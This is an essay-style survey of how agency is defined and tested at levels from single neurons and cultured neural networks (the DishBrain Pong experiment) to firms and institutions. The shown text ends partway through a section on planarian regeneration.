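# Levels of agency from neurons to institutions

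## What counts as an agent, and what a level is

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is whatever has that capacity. Philosophers have mostly studied it in human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes the standard conception, on which to act is to do something intentionally, but adds that beings incapable of intentional action may have agency too. Biologists, economists and engineers apply the word more broadly, to cells that swim toward food, insect colonies, firms, states and software. Many of these supposed agents are parts of others, which makes it hard to tell which of them did what.

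When a company closes a factory, a neuroscientist could in principle trace the closure to neurons firing in the heads of the people who voted for it. A journalist would write that the managers closed the plant, and a financial analyst that the firm closed it to cut costs. An economist might add that competition was forcing high-cost plants to close and would have closed this one sooner or later. Each account may be true, but does accepting one mean rejecting the others?

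An old argument favours the lowest-level account. The John Templeton Foundation's *Biological Agency* (2023) gives the version for living things: if all causes flow from the bottom up, and molecules have no purposes, then purposes at higher levels must be illusions. The report responds that atoms have no consciousness or emotions either, yet hardly anyone infers that people have none. This defeats the general argument but does not show that any particular higher-level account is correct.

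The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* page, imagines a Martian who can chart every physical movement on Earth but knows nothing of beliefs or desires. An Earthling predicts what somebody will do from what that person wants and thinks, and the prediction comes true. This looks like a miracle to the Martian, because so many physical steps lay between the prediction and the event. Dennett argues that patterns of belief and desire persist even when the physical details vary a great deal.

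The same reasoning works for the factory. If other managers in the same firm, given the same financial figures, would also have closed the plant, a description of the firm captures something that a description of those particular managers misses. If any firm with such costs would have closed the plant or gone bankrupt, selection among firms explains still more. If the closure depended on one director's grudge, a description of that director explains it best. The four accounts can therefore all be true descriptions of what happened, but they conflict over what would have changed the outcome, and evidence can often settle that.

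### Levels and nested systems

A level is a scale of organisation whose units are made of units from the level below, as bodies are made of cells and firms of people. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a chapter on the philosophy of biology, similarly describes hierarchy as different entities appearing at different degrees of nesting. Size alone does not make a level. A hurricane is far bigger than a bee, but it is not at a higher level because its parts are not bees or anything like them. A nested system has parts that are themselves organised systems, and a part that is itself an agent is called a subagent.

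The definitions do not imply that every level contains agents. The market in the factory story is a level above the firm, but it may have no goals of its own. The definitions also leave open how levels affect one another. *Agency as Internal Control* takes the strong view that goal-directed behaviour occurs when higher-level entities influence lower-level ones. Barandiaran (2026), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes a more cautious position, in which higher-level properties need no separate substance but do not all follow from the lower levels, and scientists can study how the levels relate.

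Agency at one level also does not rule out agency at the next. Chai and Railton (2025) observe in *Agency in Humans and AI* that an organised group may consist of agents and be capable of agency itself.

### Three ways to define an agent

Here, an agent is a system that registers its situation, has goals, and acts to bring its situation into line with them. This is close to the definition that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave in a 2011 book on groups. List restates their three conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*: an agent has states that represent how things are, has states that represent how it would like things to be, and can act on its environment on the basis of both. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes there. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes the three conditions as individually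 necessary and jointly sufficient. The conditions don't require any particular material, so a brain, a circuit board or a committee could in principle meet them.

The conditions are too broad if read loosely. A sunflower tracks the sun, and one might credit it with a goal and a crude representation. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) excludes it by requiring that an agent pursue its goal across significantly different circumstances. Pettit's example of a minimal agent is a robot that sets fallen bottles upright on a table. It has to register each bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, and adjust its wheels, grip and lift accordingly. The sunflower responds only to changes in the sun's angle. Pettit leaves it to intuition exactly how different the circumstances must be to count as "significantly different".

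Dennett defines an agent by how observers can predict it. People can predict a thing from physical laws (the physical stance), from what it was built to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system, and holds that there is no further fact about whether it is one. List thinks there is a further fact, which is whether the thing meets the three conditions, and treats successful prediction as good evidence that it does. The two views would differ on a machine that only played back responses stored in a vast table, because an observer might predict it well by ascribing beliefs to it even though nothing inside it functioned as a belief.

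Biologists and philosophers in the autonomy tradition ask for more than either, and require an agent to keep itself going. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) quotes the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh, who define agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence by regulating its own structures and activities. Pettit's robot doesn't meet this definition, because somebody else built it, charges it and repairs it, and nothing happens to it if the bottles stay down.

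Some critics doubt that biology needs the word "agency". *Biological agency*, a 2025 critique by James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, concludes that the idea is theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. According to Quanta Magazine, they argue that "agency" either renames something familiar or brings in an almost mystical force, and that explaining behaviour by an organism's agency is circular. The philosopher Samir Okasha makes a milder complaint, that the word is often a fancy synonym for flexible behaviour. Sultan replies that the agency in question is the outcome of ordinary physical processes, without conscious desire or intention. This answers the charge of mysticism, but to answer the charge of redundancy, someone would have to show that calling a given system an agent adds something that a description of its mechanism does not.

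### Profiles in place of a single scale

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, decline to choose one definition. In a working paper that they updated in July 2026, they list seven capacities, each of which a system may have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. representation: detecting and representing the environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it;
2. goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, and spending energy or thought on them;
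3. expectation: assigning expected values to the available behaviours;
4. decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion;
5. planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time;
6. learning: noticing when an outcome departs from expectation, and revising the expectation;
7. autonomy: exercising the other six without outside control.

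A motion-sensitive light switch and a single nerve cell can do little more than give one of a few fixed responses to a stimulus. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A robotic vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call the larva and the vacuum cleaner agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind. They contrast both with a grain of sand in a current, which may follow a similar path.

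Profiles are useful because no single ranking can accommodate all these systems. A chess program plans far better than a larva but has no influence over its own purpose. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, reached a similar format after comparing seven definitions from computer science. Their profiles have four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Some researchers see cognition as a smooth continuum from cells to people, while others see thresholds. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, take an approach comparable to profiles, plotting systems in a space of several dimensions and studying which regions are empty. Which dimensions to include remains an open question. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, would add coherence, meaning mechanisms that keep a system's representations consistent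 and its behaviour unified in purpose.

However, a profile describes a system without establishing whether it is an agent. Finding out whether "the firm decided" is more than a figure of speech requires a test that the firm could fail.

### Four tests

The definitions yield such procedures, and a stranger to the field can carry them out at least roughly.

The goal test is whether the system, when disturbed, reaches the same end by a different route, which makes Pettit's requirement something an experiment can check. The prediction test, which comes from Dennett, is whether treating the system as an agent predicts its behaviour better than the best available alternative. As the London Review of Books' *Dennett's Ark* summarises the view, people take up the intentional stance because no other works so well. The comparison also meets the sceptics' demand that use of the word "agent" be justified.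 The whole-over-parts test is whether the organised whole solves problems that its parts could not solve separately, an idea that Richard Watson made measurable in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023). Without this test, an observer may credit a group with what its members did individually. The own-standards test, which comes from the autonomy tradition, is whether the system itself, rather than an outsider, produces the standards by which it succeeds or fails.

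A thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the heating for longer when someone opens a window, so the room returns to 20 degrees. But it has only one way to warm the room. If someone unplugs the boiler, the thermostat keeps closing its switch, to no effect. It does about as well on the goal test as the sunflower.

A thermostat fails the prediction test because one mechanism, a switch that closes below 20 degrees, covers everything it does. We can predict its behavior by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder, but we can predict it equally well, and more simply, from the switch. Animals are different, as the philosopher Jonathan Bennett explains in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wants food" does.

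A heating system seems to pass the whole-over-parts test, because its sensor, switch and boiler together hold a temperature that none of them could hold alone. Watson's version of the test excludes the system by requiring that the competence belong to it and not come from its construction or design. The system also clearly fails the test of having its own standards, since whoever turns the dial decides what counts as too cold. Soto takes the same view of machines in general, attributing any agency they appear to have to the people who made them.

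A bacterium such as *E. coli* passes the goal test. It swims in straight runs, broken by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food around it is rising. If the food moves, the bacterium reaches it by another path. If glucose runs out and lactose is present, it makes the enzymes to digest lactose and so still gets energy, but by quite different means.

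Whether a bacterium passes the prediction test depends on what one is trying to predict. Biologists know the swimming mechanism well enough to simulate it, and the simulation can predict tumbling rates, which the description "it is looking for food" cannot. But the goal description takes far less computation, and it covers both the swimming and the change of enzymes. Bourrat and Barron (*BioScience*, 2026) argue that, in biology generally, explanations by goals can be shorter, take less computation and suggest hypotheses, but may leave out critical details and mislead.

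The bacterium does well on the other two tests. No single protein in it finds food. Its standard of success is also its own, unlike the thermostat's, because a bacterium that fails to feed stops existing, whatever any observer would prefer. DiFrisco would reply that natural selection put the goal there. Selection does explain how the cell got its standard, but it isn't an outsider setting that standard the way a person sets a thermostat.

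A crowd in a shopping mall has no goal of its own. If an exit is blocked during a fire alarm, the people stream to another, as an agent would take a new route to the same end, but they do so because each shopper is looking for a way out. If the alarm turns out to be false, the shoppers' purposes diverge and the crowd no longer keeps to any goal. Ascribing beliefs to the crowd doesn't help an observer predict anything that couldn't be predicted from the shoppers' separate aims and the width of the doors. List similarly remarks that an observer gets no explanatory benefit from calling the pedestrians on a street an agent. A crowd may also be worse at getting through a narrow door than its members would be in single file, and any standard for a good evacuation comes from the fire code, not from the crowd.

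A group can pass one test for agency and fail another, as one of Pettit's cases shows. Bathers on a beach link arms to reach a drowning child whom none of them could have reached alone. The chain easily passes the whole-over-parts test. But the bathers have no procedure for deciding what they would do together if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead, so Pettit counts the rescue as joint action, not the act of a group agent.

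### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Every verdict above depended on a choice about what to include in the system. If "the thermostat" includes the resident who sets the dial, the enlarged system sets its own standards and can light a stove when the boiler fails. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a bundle of prior commitments. They take four conditions for agency, largely from a 2009 paper in the autonomy tradition, and argue that each depends on such a commitment.

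An agent must have a boundary, but most systems can be given more than one. A person's stick, for example, may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, and whether it is can depend on which variables the modeller includes in a causal model. It must have a goal, but behaviour alone never determines what that goal is. Abel and colleagues draw on the result that a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Finally, an agent must adapt. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive only if a change in output is enough, without a change in the rule itself.

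The argument establishes that nobody can attribute agency without making such choices. It is less clear that the choices are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues also hold. Observers in physics can disagree about the speed of a train, but they have exact rules for converting one observer's figure into another's. Abel and colleagues have no such rules yet. They describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose among frames. They mention predictive power as one possible basis, which would bring back Dennett's criterion as a way to judge which frames are better.

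In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) worry that if agency is present wherever an observer can pick out a preferred state, then a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat all qualify, and the concept no longer distinguishes anything. They separate four conditions that other writers conflate. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the constraints that keep it running. Constraints are structures, such as enzymes or membranes, that channel other processes. A system is goal-directed if its organisation steers it toward states in which it survives. It is an agent if it also produces an internal organisation that lets it adjust its interactions with the environment in light of possible futures. It is open-ended if it can change which variables and actions matter to it. A thermostat does not qualify as an agent because outsiders specify its variables, sensors, effectors and criteria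 of success.

They also propose measures, which they present as first approximations. One is an index of how far a system makes its own "interpreters", the parts that turn a signal into a consequence:

$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W(i)\,\chi_{\text{internal}}(i)\,\chi_{\text{functional}}(i)}{\sum_i W(i)}$$

Each interpreter *i* has a weight *W* based on how much the system's survival depends on it. The first χ is 1 if processes inside the system maintain the interpreter and 0 if not. The second χ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting and 0 if not. If a system has three working interpreters with weights 5, 3 and 2, and maintains only the first two, its index is (5 + 3)/(5 + 3 + 2), or 8/10. A thermostat has an index of zero because it maintains none of its parts.

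In López-Díaz and Gershenson's procedure, an investigator first states the phenomenon, the scale and the supposed boundary. The investigator then separates lasting constraints from the faster processes they channel, and maps what produces or repairs what, marking what comes from outside. The next steps are to disturb each constraint, interrupt it to see whether the system restores it, and repeat the whole procedure with other boundaries and timescales. Societies, cities and institutions may have memory, coordinated control and planning, but López-Díaz and Gershenson still require proof of self-producing organisation at that scale. They do not accept complexity, or the agency of the members, as a substitute. In their comparison of different kinds of system, most of the entries for multicellular and social collectives are question marks.

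López-Díaz and Gershenson's test is harder for the company with the factory to pass than List's. List counts firms as agents, at least provisionally, because social science cannot explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson would ask whether the firm would fill the seats by its own procedures if the board resigned, and how much that would depend on company law and the courts, which are outside the firm.

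The two papers agree more about the observer's role than their titles suggest. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that closure, their word for this self-producing organisation, can only be measured from a declared perspective. But they deny that this makes the answer arbitrary, because once the investigator has fixed the boundary and the scale, an intervention can prove the claim wrong. That seems the better conclusion to draw from Abel and colleagues' own examples. It also implies that a result from any of the four tests means little unless it is reported with the boundary, scale and disturbances used.

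### Agency without consciousness, responsibility or moral status

DiFrisco points out that the ordinary word "agent" gets its meaning from how people talk to each other about intentions, freedom and personhood, so a reader who grants agency to a bacterium may feel pushed to grant it an inner life. None of the four tests detects an inner life. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts that corporations, courts and states can be agents but tentatively argues that they lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. The argument relies on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, and other philosophers dispute the conclusion.

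Moral responsibility takes more than agency. For List, an intentional agent acts on its beliefs and goals, but a moral agent must also be able to reason about what it ought to do. This difference matters when deciding who is responsible for a disaster. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Theorists of group agency often conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible, which doesn't require it to be able to feel anything.

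Moral status, which a being has when its interests count for their own sake, is a separate matter. List would give corporations some limited rights, and thinks an artificial system might deserve a stronger status if it were ever conscious. A newborn baby already has that stronger status, although it doesn't make plans and isn't responsible for anything.

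## Neurons in a dish that learn to play Pong

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, mostly from other neurons, and sends out brief electrical pulses called spikes. Brains consist largely of neurons, so single neurons or small networks of them are obvious candidates for the smallest agents within a person. Neuroscientists can test this because neurons survive for months outside a body. In the best-known experiment, DishBrain, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected living neurons to a simplified version of the arcade game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Several of the researchers worked for Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne.

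### How the culture played

The researchers spread roughly a million cells, taken from mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells, in a thin layer on a chip with about 26,000 electrodes. The software recorded from 1,024 of these and sent pulses through eight. The ball's height relative to the paddle determined which of the eight pulsed. The pulses sped up as the ball approached the paddle, from 4 per second at the far wall to 40 per second at the paddle.

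The researchers marked out two "motor" regions elsewhere on the chip. Every hundredth of a second, the software counted the spikes in each region and moved the paddle up if the first was more active, or down if the second was. The researchers fixed this layout before play, and the cells had connected at random, so nothing in a new culture favoured the right response.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of pulses at random places and times, at twice the usual voltage. Then, after a pause, a new ball set off in a random direction.

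Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute game with the remaining fifteen. They analysed 399 sessions, 239 of them played by 9 mouse cultures and 11 human ones. The rest were controls: chips holding only culture fluid, a simulated paddle moved by random noise, and living cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals about the ball. The average rally, measured in hits before a miss, lengthened significantly in the mouse cultures (*t* = 6.15) and the human cultures (*t* = 10.44), but not in any of the controls. In the last fifteen minutes, the mouse and human cultures outplayed every control group. Kidney cells, which don't fire, also showed no learning.

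The cultures' improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't mean they played well. Kagan and colleagues counted anything over three hits in a row as a long rally, and late in the game the human cultures beat only one of the three control groups by a significant margin on this measure. The human cultures also started out worse than the fluid-filled chips, which made their gain larger. The 239 sessions came from 20 cultures, so they weren't all independent. If the tests treated each session separately, the results are probably less certain than they appear.

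A follow-up experiment of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual pulses after hits and misses. Others got silence after a miss, followed by a new ball. A third group got no feedback; when they missed, the ball bounced off the back wall and play continued. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved during a session. The silence group also did better than the no-feedback group, but by a smaller margin than the usual-feedback group did. To improve, a culture therefore needed its own activity to change what happened to it next, as well as signals about the ball.

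### Why noise should work as a penalty

A rat in a maze gets food for a correct turn, but a dish of neurons has no appetite that an experimenter can use. Kagan and colleagues took their substitute from the free energy principle, a theory that one of them, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, had developed. It holds that a system which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy:

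$$F = D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\psi)\,\|\,p(\psi \mid s)\big] - \ln p(s)$$

*s* stands for the signals that reach the system and ψ for their causes outside it. The distribution *q*(ψ) is the system's current guess about those causes, which its internal state encodes. The distribution *p* is its model of how causes and signals occur together, and *p*(ψ | *s*) is the best guess that this model allows, given the signals. Free energy is the sum of two terms. The first measures the gap between the two guesses and is zero when they match. The second, called surprise, is large when the model gives the signals a low probability.

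If a culture's model assigns probability 1 to a pulse at one electrode, that pulse carries no surprise. If the model assigns equal probability to all eight electrodes, a pulse at any of them carries log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of surprise. A system can lower its free energy through perception, by improving its predictions, or through action, by bringing about the signals it expects. Perception helps little when pulses are random, so the remaining option is to avoid them, which in DishBrain was possible only by hitting the ball.

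The order of the results fits the theory. Noise after a miss produced the most learning, silence followed by an unpredictable new ball produced less, and an uninterrupted ball produced none. The researchers also measured how irregular the cells' firing was, as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, firing was less irregular during play than at rest and became more irregular after a burst of noise. But it became even more irregular after silence, which produced less learning. Random pulses would also make the firing of almost any responsive tissue more irregular, whether or not the tissue predicted anything. Kagan and colleagues call these findings supportive but not conclusive.

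### A principle that also fits pendulums

Even if the principle describes the cultures, whether that makes them agents depends on what else it describes. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) applies it to anything with a Markov blanket, a set of states through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. Sensory states carry influence inward, and active states carry it outward. A neuron's membrane, the surface of a brain or the edge of a group might supply such a boundary. In theory, then, every agent of this kind could consist of smaller ones and belong to a larger one.

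This generality is also the main objection to using the principle as a test of agency. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam gradually fall into step because each slightly shakes the beam, which moves the other. The clocks affect each other only in this way, so a theorist can draw a Markov blanket at the beam and describe each clock as inferring what the other is doing. Friston and several colleagues discussed this case in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018), calling it "mere active inference" and contrasting it with the "adaptive" kind found in organisms, whose models cover the future consequences of their own actions. The distinction is sensible, but drawing it concedes the objection, because the free energy principle doesn't supply the extra condition that separates organisms from clocks.

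Critics have also questioned whether Markov blankets exist as physical boundaries. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a Markov blanket was originally a property of a statistical model and depends on which variables the modeller included. Treating it as a physical boundary requires a further argument. Once someone has stated which boundary they chose, an intervention can test that choice, as with the boundaries that Abel and colleagues discuss.

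### Simpler explanations, and the word "sentience"

Ordinary changes in synapses, the junctions between neurons, might explain the learning without reference to prediction. Connections between neurons that are active together tend to strengthen, an effect called Hebbian plasticity, and rapid bursts of pulses promote it. A burst of 100 pulses per second just after a hit could strengthen the pathways that had just moved the paddle correctly, while four seconds of strong random pulses after a miss could disrupt those that had moved it wrongly. Kagan and colleagues also describe this mechanism, but as a possible way for cells to minimise free energy, not as a rival account. The Ness (2022), a science blog, favoured the simpler explanation that predictable stimulation reinforced random firing that happened to go in the right direction.

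The original experiment can't distinguish between these accounts, because the feedback after a hit differed from the feedback after a miss in strength, speed and duration as well as in predictability. A better test would deliver strong pulses in a fixed pattern after misses and weak, random pulses after hits. If the cultures still learned to hit the ball, something other than predictability would be driving the learning.

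Getting better at Pong is not by itself a sign of agency, or even of life, because a non-living gel has done it too. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected a water-filled polymer to the game. Electrical stimulation moves charged particles through the gel, and they drift back slowly. Their positions therefore keep a trace of where the ball has been, according to Physics World's *Electro active material learns to play Pong*. SciTechDaily reports that the gel's accuracy improved by up to 10%. But a passive trace of the ball's path does not explain DishBrain well, because the cultures without feedback also received signals about the ball and did not improve.

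The fiercest argument was over the word "sentience" in the paper's title. Kagan and colleagues wrote that their cultures showed sentience, which they defined as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, but most readers take the word to mean the capacity to feel. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), written by thirty neuroscientists and philosophers, challenged the central claim that a layer of neurons had displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior" and defended scientists' negative reaction as legitimate.

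In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant to deflate the term "sentience". In work on the free energy principle, "surprise" and "belief" are names for mathematical quantities, and they had used "sentience" in the same spirit. They suggested that future papers include glossaries. Kagan had already told Scientific American that the cells show no signs of consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth avoids the word "sentience" because some writers use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

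The reply clarifies the term, but the title is still a poor choice. Under the published definition, "sentience" adds almost nothing to "learning", which the title already mentions, and the only further claim most readers would see in the word is one Kagan denies.

### What later experiments changed

In *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace DishBrain's predecessors back to Steve Potter's "animat in a petri dish". In that work, a cultured network controlled a simulated animal and received electrical pulses that conveyed what the animal sensed. Kagan and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that they had left out some earlier work.

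Cortical Labs later compared cultures with software. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, gave three standard reinforcement-learning programs 70 rallies of practice, about as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes. By the end, the cultures averaged more hits per rally, even when the programs received input as simple as the cultures did. The comparison tests how quickly each learns, not how well it can eventually play, since such programs normally train for far longer. It is also not an independent replication, because the company and several of the authors are the same as in the earlier study.

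The most useful outside evidence comes from the University of California, Santa Cruz. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a December 2024 preprint by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, describes training small balls of mouse brain tissue to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. When performance slipped, the tissue received rapid pulses at the end of an attempt. In one condition, the software chose the neurons at random. In another, a reinforcement-learning algorithm chose pairs of neurons whose earlier stimulation had been followed by improvement. The tissue reached proficiency in 22.8% of 15-minute training periods with the algorithm, 4.4% with random choice and 2.3% with no stimulation. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) gives the rates in the published study as 46% with the algorithm and 4.5% with random choice, so the size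 of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The organoid study supports the broad finding that feedback can shape the behaviour of neurons in a dish. But it weakens the case that noise plays any particular role, because the successful training used targeted pulses. Part of the learning also took place outside the tissue, since the algorithm kept the record of what had worked. The neuroscientist Keith Hengen, who was not involved in the study, described the tissue as having "no body to sustain, no goals to pursue". After 45 minutes of rest, the tissue's performance returned to its starting level. DishBrain's cultures also seemed to relearn the game in each session.

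In 2026 Cortical Labs moved on to the shooting game Doom, using about 200,000 human neurons on a newer chip. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that the cells do better than random firing but still lose a lot, and Geo News' *Australian researchers teach brain cells to play 'Doom'* (2026) adds that they can't yet produce consistent results. The comparison with random firing doesn't show how much of the skill lies in the cells and how much in the software that translates for them. According to Futurism's *Researchers Get Human Brain Cells Running Doom*, the computer scientist Steve Furber told reporters that nobody fully understands how the neurons play or how they know what is expected of them. They may not know this at all, since plasticity could produce the improvement without it.

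### Could one neuron be an agent?

Some theorists have attributed goals to a lower level, that of single neurons. In *The Hedonistic Neuron* (1982), Harry Klopf proposed that each neuron seeks excitation and avoids inhibition, much as an animal seeks pleasure and avoids pain. When a neuron fires, the synapses that were active just before become eligible for change. If more excitation arrives shortly afterwards, the eligible excitatory synapses strengthen, and the neuron will fire more readily in similar conditions. If inhibition arrives, the eligible inhibitory synapses strengthen. Klopf assumed that a neuron's firing affects the input it receives next and that excitation rewards it.

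Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto built the idea of eligibility into reinforcement learning, and the algorithm that trained the organoids uses a version of it. But the evidence that neurons work this way is limited. In 1993 Larry Stein and colleagues applied dopamine to single cells in slices of rat hippocampus. The cells fired more bursts if the dopamine came right after a burst, but not if it came regardless of their activity. This suggests that something like reward learning can happen in a single cell. However, the reward was dopamine, not excitation. DishBrain doesn't give Klopf's idea much support either, because the pulses excite neurons after both hits and misses.

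Sebastian Seung moved the reward-seeker down to the synapse in a 2003 paper. When a spike reaches a synapse, the synapse sometimes releases its chemical transmitter and sometimes fails to. Seung suggested that the brain uses this randomness for trial and error. In simplified form, the rule is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,R\,(x - p)$$

where *w* is a quantity that raises or lowers the synapse's chance of release, η is a learning rate, *R* is a reward signal broadcast to every synapse, *x* is 1 if the synapse released transmitter and 0 if it failed, and *p* is its current probability of release. If *p* is 0.3, a release followed by a reward of 1 raises *w* by 0.7η, while a failure followed by the same reward lowers it by 0.3η. Across many trials, a network of such synapses climbs toward higher average reward, although no synapse registers what the network is doing.

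Seung showed this in simulations of spiking neurons. The assumptions are plausible, because real synapses release transmitter unreliably and dopamine reaches many of them at once. But Seung did not record from a synapse that follows the rule. The rule also requires a reward signal from elsewhere, and a layer of cortical cells in a dish has no dopamine system to send one.

In *The neuron as a direct data-driven controller* (2024), Jason Moore, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues do without the broadcast reward. They model a neuron as a controller, like the thermostat in a heating system. The neuron's output travels through other neurons, and sometimes through the body and the outside world, before returning as input. The neuron uses its past inputs and outputs to learn how to steer future inputs toward a target state, without building an explicit model of the circuit around it.

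The model accounts for several known facts that the researchers did not build into it. A synapse typically strengthens if its input arrives just before the neuron fires and weakens if the input arrives just after, and a controller would need a similar asymmetry to tell causes of its output from effects. Neurons also respond variably to the same stimulus, and a controller has to vary its output to discover what that output does. However, other theories explain these facts too. The model also assumes that a neuron can detect its own influence on its inputs, a strong assumption for a cell with thousands of them. A direct test would alter the loop between one neuron's output and its input and check whether the neuron compensates.

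### The four tests

A single neuron, with its membrane as the boundary, passes the goal test for one modest goal, keeping its activity at a typical level. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultured neurons for two days and found that their excitatory synapses grew stronger. When the researchers raised activity instead, the synapses grew weaker. Neurons can also adjust their ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current, so they have more than one way to return to their typical activity. Nobody has shown that a single neuron pursues reward with the same flexibility.

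The neuron has not yet passed the prediction test. Models of its membrane and currents predict its spikes well, and describing it as seeking reward or control has so far organised known results more than it has predicted new ones. The neuron does pass the whole-over-parts test, because no ion channel or synapse could hold the cell's activity steady alone. Like a bacterium, it also has standards of its own. It makes and replaces the parts that keep it alive, and its own regulation sets the level to which its activity returns. The reward in Seung's model would not count as such a standard, because it comes from outside the cell.

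The culture, the living layer without the chip and software, does worse on most of these tests. It shows some flexibility by returning balls from different angles, but the goal test requires a disturbance that blocks its usual route. Researchers could swap the two motor regions mid-game and see whether the culture recovers. Kagan and colleagues didn't do this, and they found that cultures whose activity was too lopsided never outplayed the controls. The prediction test is also undecided. The hypothesis that the culture avoids unpredictable input correctly ranks the three kinds of feedback, but so, roughly, does Hebbian plasticity.

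There is a stronger case that the culture passes the whole-over-parts test. Turning pulses at eight sites into the right balance of activity between distant regions takes many connected cells, and the chips without neurons did not learn to do it. The case is weaker for the organoids, because a coaching algorithm was partly responsible for their performance.

Kagan and colleagues call the goal of hitting the ball "externally defined", and the cells live just as long if the paddle never touches it. A rat that presses a lever for food also serves an experimenter's goal, but it does so because of its own hunger. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, the culture has something comparable to hunger, which the researchers merely linked to the game. The experiment with strong, regular pulses after a miss would help settle whether neurons do act this way.

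## Flatworm and frog cells that build a body

An animal begins as a fertilised egg, whose descendant cells reliably arrange themselves into organs, limbs and a face. In some animals, cells can do this again after an injury. Planarians, freshwater flatworms up to about two centimetres long, are especially good at it. If a researcher cuts off a planarian's head and tail, the trunk grows a new head at the front and a tail at the back, and growth stops when the worm is complete. The tissue behaves as if a whole worm were its goal. One way to investigate this is to interfere with the supposed goal and see whether the tissue builds something else.

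### Worms that regrow two heads

Gap junctions are tiny channels that carry electric current and small molecules between neighbouring cells. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues temporarily blocked these channels in the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. They cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms and kept the trunks for three days in water containing octanol, an alcohol that closes gap junctions. They then moved the trunks to plain spring water and examined them three weeks after the cut.

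About a quarter of the trunks had grown a second head in place of a tail. Most of the rest looked normal, and the researchers at first assumed that the drug had not affected them. They then cut both kinds of worm again.

| Worms cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated worms | Octanol | 593 | 25% two-headed, 72% normal-looking |
| Two-headed worms | Plain water | 100 | 100% two-headed |
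| Normal-looking treated worms | Plain water | 155 | 23% two-headed |
| Normal-looking treated worms | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two-headed |
| Two-headed worms | Drug that changes cell voltage | 102 | 34% one-headed |
| Normal-looking treated worms | Drug that changes cell voltage | 100 | 1% two-headed |

Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day, so it was no longer acting when the researchers recut the worms weeks later. Trunks of this size from untreated worms never grow two heads. The normal-looking worms therefore carried a change that showed only when the researchers cut them.

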